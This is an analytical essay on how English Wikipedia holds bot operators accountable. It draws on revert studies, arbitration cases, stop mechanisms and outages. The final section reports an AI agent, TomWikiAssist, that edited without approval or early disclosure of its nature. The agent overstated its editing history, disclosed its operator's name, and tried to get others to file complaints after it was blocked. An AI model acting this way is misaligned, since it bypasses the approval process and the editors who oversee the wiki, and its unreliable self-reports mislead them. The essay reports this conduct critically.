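Geiger and Halfaker doubted that most of it had been conflict. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they had some reason to want Wikipedia's system to look good. But they also knew how to read its records, and they published their data and code.

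Their opening example was Addbot, which removed interlanguage links from English Wikipedia that Wikidata had made redundant. In doing so, it undid 146,614 edits by other bots in about 20 days in March 2013, which would make it the most aggressive bot on record by the earlier study's method. Those edits had been useful when the bots made them. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied for approval on 14 February, checked with other editions, and set up a public page that tracked the work.

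Geiger and Halfaker collected all reverts between bots in seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They found 924,945, including 561,936 in articles. Half of the article reverts undid an edit that was at least 62 days old. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that article.

The two studies counted different things, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the 46% figure. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles. Two bots that each edit hundreds of thousands of pages are quite likely to undo each other's edits somewhere, and over ten years this can look like a prolonged conflict even if they never do so twice on the same page.

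A redirect about relations between Japan and the United States shows how one bot can end up reverting another. In February 2009 someone renamed the main article, adding spaces around the dash in its title, and a bot called Xqbot updated an old redirect to point to the new title. Seven months later another person removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the redirect back to the original title. This restored the redirect's earlier text exactly, so it counted as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, although both bots were running the same code. Any disagreement was between the people who renamed the article, and they were following a style guide that had apparently changed in the meantime.

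Other bots add a notice when an administrator locks a page and remove it when the lock expires, which counts as a revert. These reverts cluster at 7 and 30 days, the most common lock lengths. On the page where editors report vandals to administrators, some bots add reports and others remove them once an administrator has dealt with them. That page alone accounted for 54,946 reverts. People can also revert a bot without disagreeing with it. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* gives the example of a bot that added a date to a "citation needed" tag before someone deleted the whole paragraph.

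Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by their edit summaries to find out how common each kind of revert was. They wrote over 60 search patterns, checked random samples from each category, and revised the patterns when they found mistakes. Fixing redirects and maintaining interlanguage links made up 95.8% of the reverts in articles.

They estimated that at most 4% of the reverts were real conflicts between bots with incompatible instructions about an article's content. Their best estimate was about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts. To reach it, they kept only cases in which the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on a page and less than 180 days had passed between an edit and its revert, then removed the kinds they knew to be routine. This estimate may still be too high, because they had not been able to classify about a third of the 3,007 reverts. However, the filter would miss a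 real conflict that moved very slowly or ended after one revert.

The clear conflicts were mostly small. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in an unnecessarily long form. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot put the long form back the next day. The conflict went on from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts, until someone mentioned it and an operator fixed it. Readers would have seen no difference, which is probably why the conflict lasted so long.

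Another conflict arose because an administrator updated one bot's instructions but forgot the other's. Cydebot moved video game articles to a category with a longer name, and RussBot, still following an old redirect, moved them back. RussBot's operator noticed, removed the redirect and told Cydebot's operator what had happened.

A disagreement over whether Mathbot's lists should link to redirects was more serious because the people involved wanted different things. It took dozens of editors two months and 17,500 words of discussion to settle it.

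Geiger and Halfaker reported that editors had already noticed and resolved every real conflict they examined. This is encouraging, although conflicts that people have discussed are easier for researchers to recognise. Their results show fairly convincingly that the number of reverts is a bad measure of how well people supervise bots. Someone reading a log can see that one account restored an earlier version of a page, but to understand why, they have to know what each bot was for and what people had asked it to do.

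Logs can also make a faulty bot look fine. In July 2016 Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to references whose links had died, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead, while its edit summaries still described the changes as rescuing sources. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, kept restoring them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. Several editors complained, and Cyberbot II's operator quickly switched it off and fixed the bug. If AnomieBOT had not been repairing the damage, there would have been no reverts to alert editors, and the misleading summaries would have made the deletions look helpful.

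## What the human operator answers for

When Cyberbot II was deleting references, editors could complain to its operator. Wikipedia's bot policy treats a bot's account as an alternative account of its operator, so the bot's edits count as the operator's, and every rule that applies to the operator also applies to the bot. For instance, an editor who is barred from editing a certain subject may not use a bot to edit it.

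### The operator's duties

Naming the operator on the bot's user page tells people that a person runs the bot. Geiger reports that operators get frustrated when editors mistake a bot's work for a feature of the site's software. Someone who makes that mistake about a bad edit won't look for a person who could fix it.

The policy also makes it a condition of running any bot that operators answer questions promptly and civilly, normally on English Wikipedia. An email address or a GitHub page can supplement this but not replace it, because GitHub requires a separate registration and an email can reveal who the writer is. Operators who may be unable to reply should at least make sure that other people can.

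If a bot malfunctions, its operator must repair the damage. The February 2012 rewrite of the policy repeated this duty for trials because some operators had fixed nothing until the approvals group pointed out the mistakes. It makes sense to give operators this work because they know what the program did and can often write another to reverse it, whereas other editors would have to go through the pages one by one.

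Finally, the operator must keep the bot within its approved task. Operators of adminbots have a stricter duty of care. They should watch these bots closely during trials and after any code change, and neglecting an adminbot counts as misuse of administrator tools.

### Why others don't share the responsibility

Some bots check a wiki page before they edit, so that other people can turn them off by changing that page. Under the policy, operators who set this up "retain all responsibility for their bot account's edits". The policy doesn't give a reason, but a person who can turn a bot off usually can't correct its code. If responsibility passed to anyone who could turn the bot off, operators could avoid it by adding an off switch, and other editors would have a reason not to use the switch.

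The approvals group can withdraw its approval of a task, but it has no authority over the operators themselves. At most, its members can offer to mediate. Their programming experience is a good reason to trust their opinion of a search pattern, but not their opinion of how an operator treats other people. In the Betacommand case, described below, one arbitrator was uneasy about relying on the group even for questions of policy, since its original job had been technical checking.

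Complaints about a bot and complaints about its operator go to different places, even though they often arise from the same edits. The worst disputes about operators have gone to the Arbitration Committee.

### Betacommand

Wikipedia allows copyrighted images under narrow conditions, and someone has to document each image's source, the grounds for using it and the article it appears in. BetacommandBot looked for images that did not meet these requirements, tagged them and notified the uploaders, who generally had seven days to fix the problem before an administrator could delete the image. Betacommand and the bot handled tens of thousands of images this way.

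The committee had judged Betacommand once before. In 2007 it unanimously found a series of errors and misjudgments, including misuse of automated tools, and removed Betacommand's administrator rights. A second case closed in April 2008. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Requests for arbitration/Betacommand 2/Proposed decision*, a copy of the page where the arbitrators voted, shows that they considered much of the work commendable but criticised the operator's conduct:

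- Betacommand had often been grossly uncivil, mostly in disputes about the bots.
- Many people whose images the bot tagged could not get a useful answer.
- In February 2008, in admitted retaliation for criticism, Betacommand had the bot post about 50 notices on the critic's talk page. They concerned images that the critic had nothing to do with.
- In March, after a request for an opt-out, Betacommand created one but required anyone who used it to give up the right to complain about the bots.
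- The bot had done several tasks without approval.

None of these was a bug. The bot posted the 50 notices because its operator told it to.

The arbitrators also thought some of Betacommand's critics had overreacted. Their discussion of the case's scope, in Wikipedia's *Requests for arbitration/Betacommand 2/Proposed decision* (2008), covered attacks on Betacommand and on others who enforced the image rules.

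The committee held that bot operators, like administrators, have "a heightened responsibility to the community". Anyone who misuses automated tools, even in good faith, or repeatedly fails to respond properly to concerns about them may lose access to them. The committee did not pass an earlier draft that described bots as in effect an extension of MediaWiki and treated their work as an expression of the site's policy. That draft would have given BetacommandBot's tags more authority than an editor's opinion. One arbitrator objected that running a bot expressed policy no more than fast manual editing did.

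The penalties were mild. The committee instructed Betacommand to be civil, to keep the bots within their approvals and not to retaliate again. It also urged Betacommand to answer questions and to offer an opt-out without unnecessary conditions. A proposal to make the bot obey the exclusion tag on user talk pages failed, partly because some arbitrators did not want to make policy for everyone. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2008) noted that the committee also asked editors to consider whether the approvals group's procedures needed updating.

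The arbitrators disagreed about how many replies one person could write. One of them thought it unreasonable to expect individual replies, given how many images the bot tagged, and recommended a page of common questions. The committee therefore let Betacommand refer people elsewhere. If a bot tags 30,000 images and one uploader in fifty writes back, the operator has 600 messages to answer, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each. But the operator also decides how fast the bot runs, so one who falls behind can slow it down until the replies catch up.

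Betacommand was later banned, and in July 2009 the committee voted to lift the ban under strict conditions (seresin, 2009, *The Report on Lengthy Litigation*). A third case closed in February 2012 (Lord Roem and Zhang, 2012, *Betacommand 3 closed, proposed decision in Civility enforcement, AUSC candidates announced*). By then Betacommand was editing under restrictions that other editors had imposed. The committee considered these restrictions justified but replaced them because people kept arguing about what they meant (Arbitration Committee, *Arbitration/Index/Cases/2012*). It banned Betacommand for at least a year. To return, Betacommand would have to submit a plan showing an understanding of what had gone wrong, and other editors would then comment on it.

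### Rich Farmbrough

Rich Farmbrough, who had suggested the exclusion tag, ran a bot called SmackBot, later renamed Helpful Pixie Bot. It added dates to maintenance tags, checked the formatting of book numbers and made other small fixes to articles. *The Farmbrough amendment request* (Neotarf, 2013) reported that Farmbrough tested new tasks extensively by hand before applying for approval. In one typical case, he checked and saved more than 3,000 edits over six or seven weeks.

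The trouble began in September 2010, when Farmbrough changed the bot's general tidying and other editors objected. By Farmbrough's account, agreeing to reverse the changes and then rewriting the whole bot did not stop the complaints. One observer explained that only a small fraction of the edits contained errors, but the bot made so many edits that the people looking after the articles lost an enormous amount of time.

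The dispute reached the Arbitration Committee in 2012. Most of the evidence submitted concerned whether Farmbrough had used bots to make edits that existing editing restrictions prohibited (The Signpost, 2012).

Lord Roem (2012) reported in *Proposed decision in Rich Farmbrough, two open cases* that a draft decision would have removed Farmbrough's administrator rights and imposed a ban of up to a year. In its final decision, the committee left out the ban but revoked the administrator rights and indefinitely prohibited Farmbrough from using "any automation whatsoever". Any edit that reasonably appeared automated would be presumed to be automated. An editor, Kumioko, later wrote on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page that there had also been findings about misuse of administrator tools and about Farmbrough unblocking SmackBot, although the SmackBot finding no longer stood by January 2013.

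The restriction on Farmbrough covered how he edited, whether or not the edits caused harm, which reversed the usual approach to bot-like editing. The Signpost (2012) reported that on 19 May an editor called Nobody Ent asked the committee to amend the wording, which the editor considered "overly broad and vague". A later motion required Farmbrough to edit only by pressing "edit" and typing.

On 25 March 2013 somebody reported Farmbrough for breaking the restriction. The administrator who handled the report thought such repetitive changes were very unlikely without at least copy-and-paste or search-and-replace, and counted both as automation because they produce the effect of many keystrokes with only a few. Farmbrough pointed out that the caps lock key does that too. The administrator blocked Farmbrough for a year, less than 13 hours after the report.

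Farmbrough said that the edit contained a manual error. In a comment on Neotarf's article, Guy Macon made a better case that the edit was automated. It had removed opening quotation marks from titles but left some of the closing ones, depending on whether code for italics came next. A badly written search-and-replace would do that, but a person removing the marks by hand would probably take out both.

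T. Canens, one of the arbitrators, defended the total ban on the grounds that Farmbrough made so many automated edits that a rule against only the bad ones would not have worked. This seems right, because other editors would still have had to check everything to find the bad ones. Jclemens, a former arbitrator, said the ban was supposed to help Farmbrough sympathise with the people affected by the mistakes, by requiring Farmbrough to type every edit as most newcomers do. Jclemens thought the committee would have lifted the ban long before if Farmbrough had complied.

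Neotarf's article relies heavily on Farmbrough's version of events, as several editors complained in the comments. It is better evidence of how the restriction worked than of whether Farmbrough deserved it.

### Faults and responses

Operators have a duty to repair damage whether or not they were careless. Punishment usually depends more on how they behave once people complain. The editor 28bytes made this point in January 2013, writing that "there's a difference between responsible and infallible".

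Repeated malfunctions evidently did not ruin the standing of one operator who dealt with them. Addshore, an administrator, said in the same discussion that their own bot had been blocked six times, twice by Addshore, because a block was the easiest way to switch it off at once. That month Addshore also applied to join the approvals group, and by June was approving other people's bots.

Repairing the damage is not always enough, as ElphiBot's operators found when they left the bug unfixed. Under the committee's stricter principle, people can lose the use of automated tools even if they misused them in good faith. Farmbrough responded to at least some of the complaints, but even a polite and helpful operator takes up other people's time if the bot keeps making mistakes.

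### Can the operator foresee the edits?

It seems fairest to hold operators responsible for edits they could have foreseen. An ordinary bot applies the same rules each time, so its operator can usually predict what kind of edits it will make, though not every edit. But an editor called Werieth described bots that had run without bugs for so long that their operators no longer watched them. These bots started breaking things when somebody changed a guideline or a page they depended on without telling the operator.

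A bot can also spread a mistake that somebody else made. In August 2012 the editor Meco complained that EmausBot kept restoring an interlanguage link that Meco had removed. Anomie explained that such bots copied links that people had entered, so a wrong link probably came from someone's error on another wiki.

Shared code also makes it less clear what an operator answers for. In December 2013 Josh Parris proposed that all bots share a set of small corrections that would update automatically, as a web browser does. Rjwilmsi, who worked on AutoWikiBrowser's code, asked whether an operator would have to explain edits that came from the shared part. Under the plan, a bot could begin making a new kind of edit without its operator having changed anything.

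The bot policy makes no exception for other people's code, and with good reason, since the operator chose to run the code and can stop running it. If every operator could blame the library, nobody would be responsible for cleaning up a particular page. It is more sensible for each operator to repair the edits made from their own account while the library's developers fix the bug once for everybody. But it would be unfair to treat the operator as careless unless they kept running the code after learning of the fault.

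### Can other editors reach the operator?

Many bots run on a timer, so they can keep editing long after their operators lose interest. Under the policy's rule for inactive operators, a bot loses its flag and approvals after a week's notice, but only if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years. The rule doesn't cover a bot that still edits every day after its operator has left. Editors who complain about such a bot get no answer and have to ask an administrator to block it.

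Another operator can take over a bot's work, but not necessarily its code. Anomie's bot took over dating maintenance tags from SmackBot because, Anomie wrote, SmackBot's operator, Farmbrough, could not keep it unblocked. Anomie said the new bot used none of Farmbrough's code, which as far as Anomie knew had never been published. According to Neotarf, nobody took over SmackBot's general tidying.

Even operators who stay have limited time. When an editor called Elvey proposed telling operators explicitly that they must support their bots, Headbomb replied that operators are volunteers and that nobody can demand more time than they are willing to give. That is a fair answer to a request for a new feature, but it is less convincing when a bot has damaged articles, because the people who would otherwise have to repair them are volunteers too.

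### What the operator has to lose

Most operators are unpaid and many use pseudonyms, so complaints on Wikipedia are unlikely to affect their income or employment. But they can lose their bots, any administrator rights they have and, in the worst cases, an account they have built up over years. This is another reason to require that applicants be editors in good standing, because an editor with a long record has a reputation to protect and can't abandon an account as easily as a newcomer can.

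The deterrent doesn't always work. Betacommand lost administrator rights in 2007 and was still in conflict with other editors five years later. Farmbrough, one of the site's most prolific editors, had much to lose but still repeatedly contested his restrictions.

Strict accountability may also deter people who would run useful bots. Neotarf quoted a commenter who had spoken to several editors who wanted to run bots but feared that a "zero defect mentality" would get them banned for a mistake. Kumioko argued that Wikipedia lost tens of thousands of useful edits every month it went without Farmbrough's bots. Nick-D replied that Farmbrough had received so many chances that other operators were hardly in danger. Addshore's experience supports Nick-D's view, and one anonymous report of private conversations is weak evidence that many people stayed away.

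Operators can have reason to worry even if they do not expect a ban. Farmbrough complained of the constant threat of having to spend "days and weeks" on noticeboards and arbitration cases. Even an operator who has done nothing wrong and wins the argument can lose that time.

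## Stopping a bot and withdrawing its approval

Operators can switch off their own bots at any time, but other editors need ways to stop a bot when its operator is asleep, has stopped replying or doesn't accept that anything is wrong. English Wikipedia gives them several, from a message on a talk page to the removal of the bot's approval.

### Messages and stop buttons

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, people should raise a minor problem on the operator's or the bot's talk page, assume good faith and not panic. This suits bugs that do little harm while people wait for a reply, and complaints about trivial changes to a page's code. Undoing such a change is usually just as trivial and clutters watchlists again, so editors should normally leave it alone and tell the operator.

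If a bot is causing a significant problem, or if the trouble continues and the operator has not replied, editors should use the stop button before discussing the problem. Many bots have a stop button on their user page. It often works through a control page, which is a wiki page that the bot checks as it runs. Anyone who can edit that page can turn the bot off. Some bots let people turn off only the task that has gone wrong.

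How quickly a bot stops depends on how often it checks its control page. If it checks before every edit, it stops almost at once. If it checks every ten minutes and makes the usual maximum of twenty edits a minute, it could make 200 more edits before stopping.

Vandals would want to switch off a bot that reverts their edits, so the policy suggests restricting who can edit the control page if necessary. Only administrators are meant to use the emergency shutoff button on ClueBot NG's Wikipedia user page, and everyone else has to report a malfunction on a noticeboard. Reporting takes longer, but the restriction seems sensible for this bot.

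A more basic weakness of stop buttons is that they rely on the program they are meant to stop. An operator may have left out the check for a stop request or written it badly, and someone who never applied for approval may not know that other editors expect a bot to have one.

Somebody also has to notice the problem. In August 2008, the editor Kaldari complained on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page that a malfunctioning bot had already made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours by the time Kaldari checked a watchlist in the morning. Kaldari suggested limiting new bots to perhaps five edits a minute for their first 1,000 edits. Another editor replied that trials usually stop at 50 or 100 edits, so the speed doesn't matter.

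The reply is right about bots on trial. Kaldari's limit would still have allowed 600 edits in those two hours, while a 50-edit trial limits the damage to 50 edits even if nobody is watching. But speed still matters for bots that break after approval, when the trial limit no longer applies.

### Blocks

Any administrator can block a bot. A block works even if the bot's code is faulty, because MediaWiki rejects the account's edits. Other editors can use the administrators' noticeboard to request a block if the bot has no stop button or the matter is urgent, and they must tell the operator about the discussion.

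Administrators may block a bot that has no approval, goes beyond its approved task or otherwise breaks the bot policy. They may also block one that edits while logged out or from the wrong account.

A full block stops everything the account does, including any tasks that are working properly. This is a good reason to run each task from a separate account, which the policy suggests operators may want to do. Wikipedia's blocking policy also allows administrators to block an account from certain pages only. That could help with a bot that keeps damaging the same few articles, but not with one that is damaging thousands.

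Under the blocking policy, blocks are meant to prevent damage or disruption, not to punish people. This is clearer for a bot than for a person, because blocking a bot's account need not stop its operator from editing, and an administrator can lift the block once the operator has fixed the fault. Addshore blocked their own bot twice and evidently did not consider it shameful.

An administrator may block an unapproved bot on sight, even if every edit so far has been good. The argument for allowing this is that nobody has checked the bot. If administrators had to prove harm first, they would be doing the approvals group's work while the bot kept editing, perhaps faster than they could check its edits.

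Requiring proof of harm would also reward operators for not applying. They would avoid the questions and the wait for a trial, and could run their bots until someone else found a mistake.

The main risk is that an administrator blocks a person who merely edits like a machine. To limit the harm from such a mistake, the bot policy recommends a "soft" block, which stops the account without blocking the person's internet address. The block has no end date and lasts until an administrator lifts it, for example because the editor has explained the edits or agreed to apply for approval. A one-day block would make little sense, since the program could start again the next day.

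A blocked editor can usually still write on their own talk page and appeal there. According to Wikipedia's guide to appealing a block, an uninvolved administrator normally decides clear cases after looking at the editing history and the reasons for the block. The reviewer may ask the blocking administrator for comments as a courtesy. Appeals can take a few hours to a few days, and a major discussion can take a week or more. Administrators who disagree about a block should seek consensus instead of repeatedly blocking and unblocking the account.

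An appeal against a block should be fairly simple if the bot had a bug, because the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the operator has fixed it. An appeal is harder when the bot works as designed but people no longer want the task done, because lifting or keeping the block doesn't settle whether the task should continue.

### Re-examination and lapse of approval

Anyone who thinks a bot should lose its approval can ask for a re-examination on the bots' noticeboard. Operators whose requests for approval failed can appeal there too. Some cases need a wider request for comment. The result may be to revoke or grant approval for a task, add or remove the bot flag, or impose new conditions.

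This procedure has not always been obvious. On Wikipedia's bot approvals talk page (*Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5*), an editor who wanted one of Betacommand's tasks reviewed had to ask the approvals group how it reviewed existing approvals.

Removing a bot's flag makes its edits easier to see but does not stop it from editing. Once its approval is revoked, an administrator may block the bot if it continues the task.

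Removing an adminbot's administrator rights immediately stops it from deleting pages or blocking accounts. Under the bot policy, operators should shut down an adminbot at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. If an administrator loses their own rights, their adminbots lose theirs at the same time, unless the administrator stepped down voluntarily and without controversy.

Even without a complaint, approval lapses after a week's notice once a bot and its operator have both been inactive for two years. An operator who returns must file a new request to restart the bot. Members of the Bot Approvals Group also lose their places, after a week's notice, if they go two years without any bot-related activity.

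Templates and guidelines can change in two years, so a bot that was once harmless may no longer be. An abandoned account with a bot flag is also a security risk, because anyone who got its password could make edits that most people checking recent changes would not see.

### Anybot

Anybot created 4,092 articles about algae by copying information from AlgaeBase, an online database. In late June 2009, The Signpost (2009) reported that editors had deleted 4,077 of them after a single discussion, possibly the most pages deleted that way up to then. According to the deletion discussion, the bot had introduced "numerous serious errors into more-or-less every article".

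Kleopatra, an editor who had worked on algae articles for years, told Mono (2010), in the interview *WikiProject Algae*, that a bot had created articles on cyanobacteria with summary boxes listing them as eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. This was a basic error. Scientists who study algae have traditionally studied cyanobacteria too, but cyanobacteria are bacteria, and their cells have no nucleus. Kleopatra did not name the bot, but described a big controversy over articles made from a database and the deletion of thousands of them, which fits Anybot.

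A program could easily make this mistake. A template that treats every alga as a eukaryote is wrong for every cyanobacterium, even though it is right for most algae. Most readers and editors would not notice. Kleopatra told Mono that few editors worked on algae, although many others who knew little about the subject maintained the more familiar articles by reverting vandalism and correcting spelling, templates and categories. Such editors can maintain an article for years without realising that its summary box classifies a bacterium as a eukaryote.

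The number of people watching a page is a poor guide to whether anyone will catch a bot's mistakes. Anyone can see that a bot has blanked a page, but spotting the errors in Anybot's articles required knowledge of algae. A trial reviewed only by programmers would have the same weakness, because they could confirm that the bot had filled in every box without knowing whether the contents were true.

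Stopping the bot could not fix the articles it had already created. Editors can undo a bot's damage to an older article by restoring the previous version, but an article the bot created has no previous version, so someone has to correct or delete it.

Editors tried and failed to correct the errors with a bot. A second program might have fixed a single repeated error, for instance by changing the classification in every article on a list of cyanobacteria. But it would have needed a separate rule for each kind of error, and someone would have had to identify every kind first. Correcting all 4,092 articles by hand, at ten minutes each, would have taken 682 hours, or about 17 weeks of full-time work for one of the few people able to do it.

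Deletion was therefore probably the right choice, even though it removed whatever the bot had got right. Anyone who wanted to write a proper article on one of these species could start again without first working out which parts of the old one were correct. Handling the articles together also saved a great deal of time, since editors usually discuss each article proposed for deletion for a week.

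### Bots that Wikidata replaced

The bots that maintained interlanguage links became unnecessary on English Wikipedia once Wikidata took over the links in 2013. Addbot then removed the old links.

Addbot had approval, so there was no reason to stop it. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) open their study of bot conflict with a deliberately one-sided account of its work, describing it as a "20-day rampage" that nobody stopped.

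Under the current bot policy, a bot may remove an interlanguage link from an English Wikipedia article only if Wikidata already has the link, so the information is not lost.

The rule that these bots should add links on Wikidata where possible limits all of them at once, so nobody has to re-examine dozens of approvals. A policy change like this can in effect end a task even if nobody revokes the approval, which stays in the archive. A bot that kept adding ordinary links to English articles would now be breaking the bot policy, and an administrator could block it.

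The two-year rule removes the flags of only some inactive bots. Under this rule, an interlanguage bot that stopped in 2013 keeps its flag if its operator still edits. This is mostly harmless, but it makes a list of approved tasks a poor guide to which bots are running.

People knew these bots' work had become redundant because they had planned the move to Wikidata, so nobody had to find a fault in the bots. A smaller change could easily go unnoticed, because each edit may still look correct to someone who checks it, even when the job is no longer needed.

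### When people rely on a bot

Stopping most bots does little harm. Suppose a bot adds dates to maintenance tags at twenty edits a minute and gets one in ten wrong. Stopping it for an hour prevents 120 bad edits and delays 1,080 good ones, but readers would hardly notice even a day's delay. It makes sense to stop such a bot first and discuss it afterwards. The decision is harder if the bot protects pages from vandalism.

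KrinkleBot ran on Wikimedia Commons, the image library that Wikipedia's editions share, and protected pictures that were about to appear on English Wikipedia's Main Page. In October 2014 it was inactive for a few days, leaving pictures unprotected. Somebody took advantage of this to replace the picture for the day's featured article with pornography.

The editor who reported this on Wikipedia's bot requests page (*Bot requests/Archive 62*, 2014) had already asked for a backup in November 2013, and another editor, Legoktm, had got as far as filing a request for approval. A backup might not seem urgent because when a bot that prevents damage stops, nothing looks wrong until someone exploits the gap.

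ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, each time for days or weeks. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treats these outages as natural experiments and compares how long bad edits lasted with and without the bot.

Geiger and Halfaker mainly measured time to revert, the interval between an edit and the later edit that undoes it. They also introduced a way to show how quickly three groups of reviewers acted, namely bots, people using tools, and people working without them.

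While the bot was down, the overall time to revert almost doubled. A significantly smaller share of the edits made in those periods was reverted at first, but Geiger and Halfaker found that the edits were eventually reverted. They concluded that other people and programs took over the work but did it much more slowly.

A simple model shows roughly what a doubling means. Suppose the bot handles a share *s* of all the edits that will eventually be reverted, and does so almost instantly. Other reviewers take an average time *T* to deal with the rest. If they also take *T* to deal with the bot's share when it is down, then

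average time without the bot ÷ average time with it = *T* ÷ [(1 − *s*)*T*] = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

If the bot handles 40% of the reverts, its absence makes the average time to revert 1.67 times as long. At 50%, the average doubles. An almost doubled average would therefore fit a bot that did a little under half of the work, which is plausible because ClueBot NG's published settings caught 40% to 55% of vandalism. The model leaves out at least one possible delay, which is that reviewers with twice as much to do may also take longer over each edit. The average would then more than double even at 50%.

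The delay matters to readers even if someone eventually removes all the vandalism. If an article gets 1,000 views an hour, about 170 people will load an abusive sentence that stays up for ten minutes, and about 330 will if it stays up for twenty.

ClueBot NG also could not revert good edits during the outages, a benefit that time to revert does not measure. But the measure excludes vandalism that no one ever finds, because it covers only edits that somebody eventually undid.

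The outages in this study lasted days or weeks, and volunteers who put in extra hours for two weeks might not do so for a year, so the study does not show that Wikipedia could easily do without the bot. As in any natural experiment, something else may also have changed at the same time, although this is less likely to explain the results because there were four outages.

The results are also old. By 2022 and 2023, ClueBot NG was making only about a tenth as many reverts a day as in its early years, so a similar outage would probably have had a much smaller effect. The effect might not have been much smaller if other filters had taken over its work and failed at the same time.

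Other reviewers eventually caught up while ClueBot NG was down, which is reassuring for an administrator deciding whether to block it. If the bot began reverting large numbers of good edits, a block of a few hours would leave some vandalism up for longer, but people would probably find most of it. KrinkleBot's absence was harder to cover, because somebody had to protect each picture before it reached the Main Page. Before blocking a bot like that, an administrator should arrange for someone to protect the pictures by hand.

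## Knowing that an editor is a machine, and who runs it

People have to notice a bot before they can stop it. This is easy with an approved bot, because its account name shows that a program is editing and its user page identifies the operator. In 2026, AI agents edited several public wikis without approval, and other people had to work out what the accounts were and who ran them.

Disclosure is an account stating that it is automated, detection is other people working that out for themselves, and attribution is identifying the person or company responsible. Each can happen without the others. An account can state that it is an AI agent without revealing who runs it, and a moderator can delete thousands of machine-made pages without learning where they came from.

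When an automated account discloses that it is automated, other editors don't have to guess. An administrator who detects that an account is automated can block it without knowing who runs it. Knowing who runs it matters most after the block, because the operator has to repair the damage and is usually the only person who can change the program. Wikipedia editors don't need the operator's legal name for this. Many operators of approved bots use pseudonyms, and other editors can hold them to account because each has an editing record and answers messages.

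### TomWikiAssist

TomWikiAssist was an AI agent that ran on Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act by itself. It began editing in the first week of March 2026, according to The Wikipedian. It wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and its new articles included Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight.

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent, ran the agent. He told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), which relied on reporting by 404 Media. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was "a bunch of important stuff missing" from Wikipedia and reports that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding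 it. His instruction did not specify a task, a list of pages or a limit on the number of edits, all of which he would have had to describe in a request for approval.

Volunteers who check new articles recognised the agent's writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. They had help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors that has kept a guide to the signs of such writing since 2023. The Wikipedian considered the article on Long Bets a competent summary, with formatting that would pass a casual review but not an expert's.

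Accounts differ on how long the agent had been editing by then. The agent wrote on its blog that it had "been editing for weeks", and Barrientos also says weeks in *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*. By The Wikipedian's dates, it had been editing for six days at most. The agent's account of its own history is weak evidence, and The Wikipedian seems more reliable because its author worked from the talk pages, although with Claude's help in analysing them.

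Accounts also differ on how much the agent edited. It wrote that it had been "editing at scale", whereas The Wikipedian described its pace and volume as those of a human editor. Neither gives a number. The patrollers noticed the agent because of its prose, so they might have missed one that only sorted articles into categories.

Soon after the patrollers flagged it, the agent added a notice to its user page stating that an AI agent operated the account and took "responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its contributions. The notice came too late to save the patrollers the work of detecting it. The promise of responsibility also meant little, because the bot policy makes the operator responsible and the notice did not identify one.

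The disclosure was still useful because it told readers that an Anthropic model had written the article on Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed for training language models. Wikipedia expects people who write about their employer's products to declare the connection, and readers have much the same reason to want to know when a model writes about its developer's work.

Chaotic Enby, an administrator, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Barrientos writes of "new anti-bot rules", but the agent was writing about its block by 12 March, and the guideline against AI-generated text dates from 20 March. The bot policy was sufficient grounds for the block. According to The Wikipedian, the agent's new articles also broke the November 2025 guideline against generating articles from scratch. In *The Interrogation*, a post on its blog, TomWikiAssist (2026) wrote that it had not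 filed for approval and that the block was "fair".

Editors also tried to stop the agent by posting a text string meant to trigger its model's safety features. According to The Wikipedian, the string worked once and later failed; according to Gizmodo, it did not work.

### The questions and the complaint

After the block, the agent could still edit its own talk page. Less than a week later, Chaotic Enby asked it there what it had been for. The agent replied at length and gave a full name for its operator.

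Chaotic Enby also asked whether the operator had told the agent to edit Wikipedia. It replied that he had "set a general direction" and that it had chosen the articles itself. According to the agent's blog, he did not review the edits before they went live and learned about them the same way the editors did.

The agent then posted a complaint about an editor's conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It objected to the word "clanker", a slur for robots, and argued that asking who ran the account was an attack on a private individual. Because the block kept it from posting on the administrators' noticeboard, it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing the complaint there. It then lost access to the talk page as well.

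The complaint about identity mixed two kinds of question. Editors may ask who operates a bot, because the policy requires an operator they can reach. A Wikipedia username would have been enough to answer that. But according to the agent's blog, one editor also asked for the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts. Wikipedia strictly prohibits revealing people's real identities, so objecting to that request had some basis. The agent declined it, although it had already published the operator's full name.

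A name given by a language model is also poor evidence of who runs an editor, because a model can produce a false name as easily as a true one. If this one had been false, a stranger could have been blamed for the edits. The Wikipedian contacted the person it believed to be the operator but had no reply when it published. The attribution became reliable only when Jacobs told 404 Media that he had set the agent loose on Wikipedia.

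### What the operator said

Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to editors' efforts to find out who was running the agent. According to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, he told the journalism publication Nieman Lab that he did not see what the big deal was and thought Wikipedia's community was burying its head in the sand. The agent did little damage, and according to The Wikipedian it caused far more drama on its talk page than harm to the encyclopedia. But the editors were looking for information that Jacobs should have given them before the agent's first edit.

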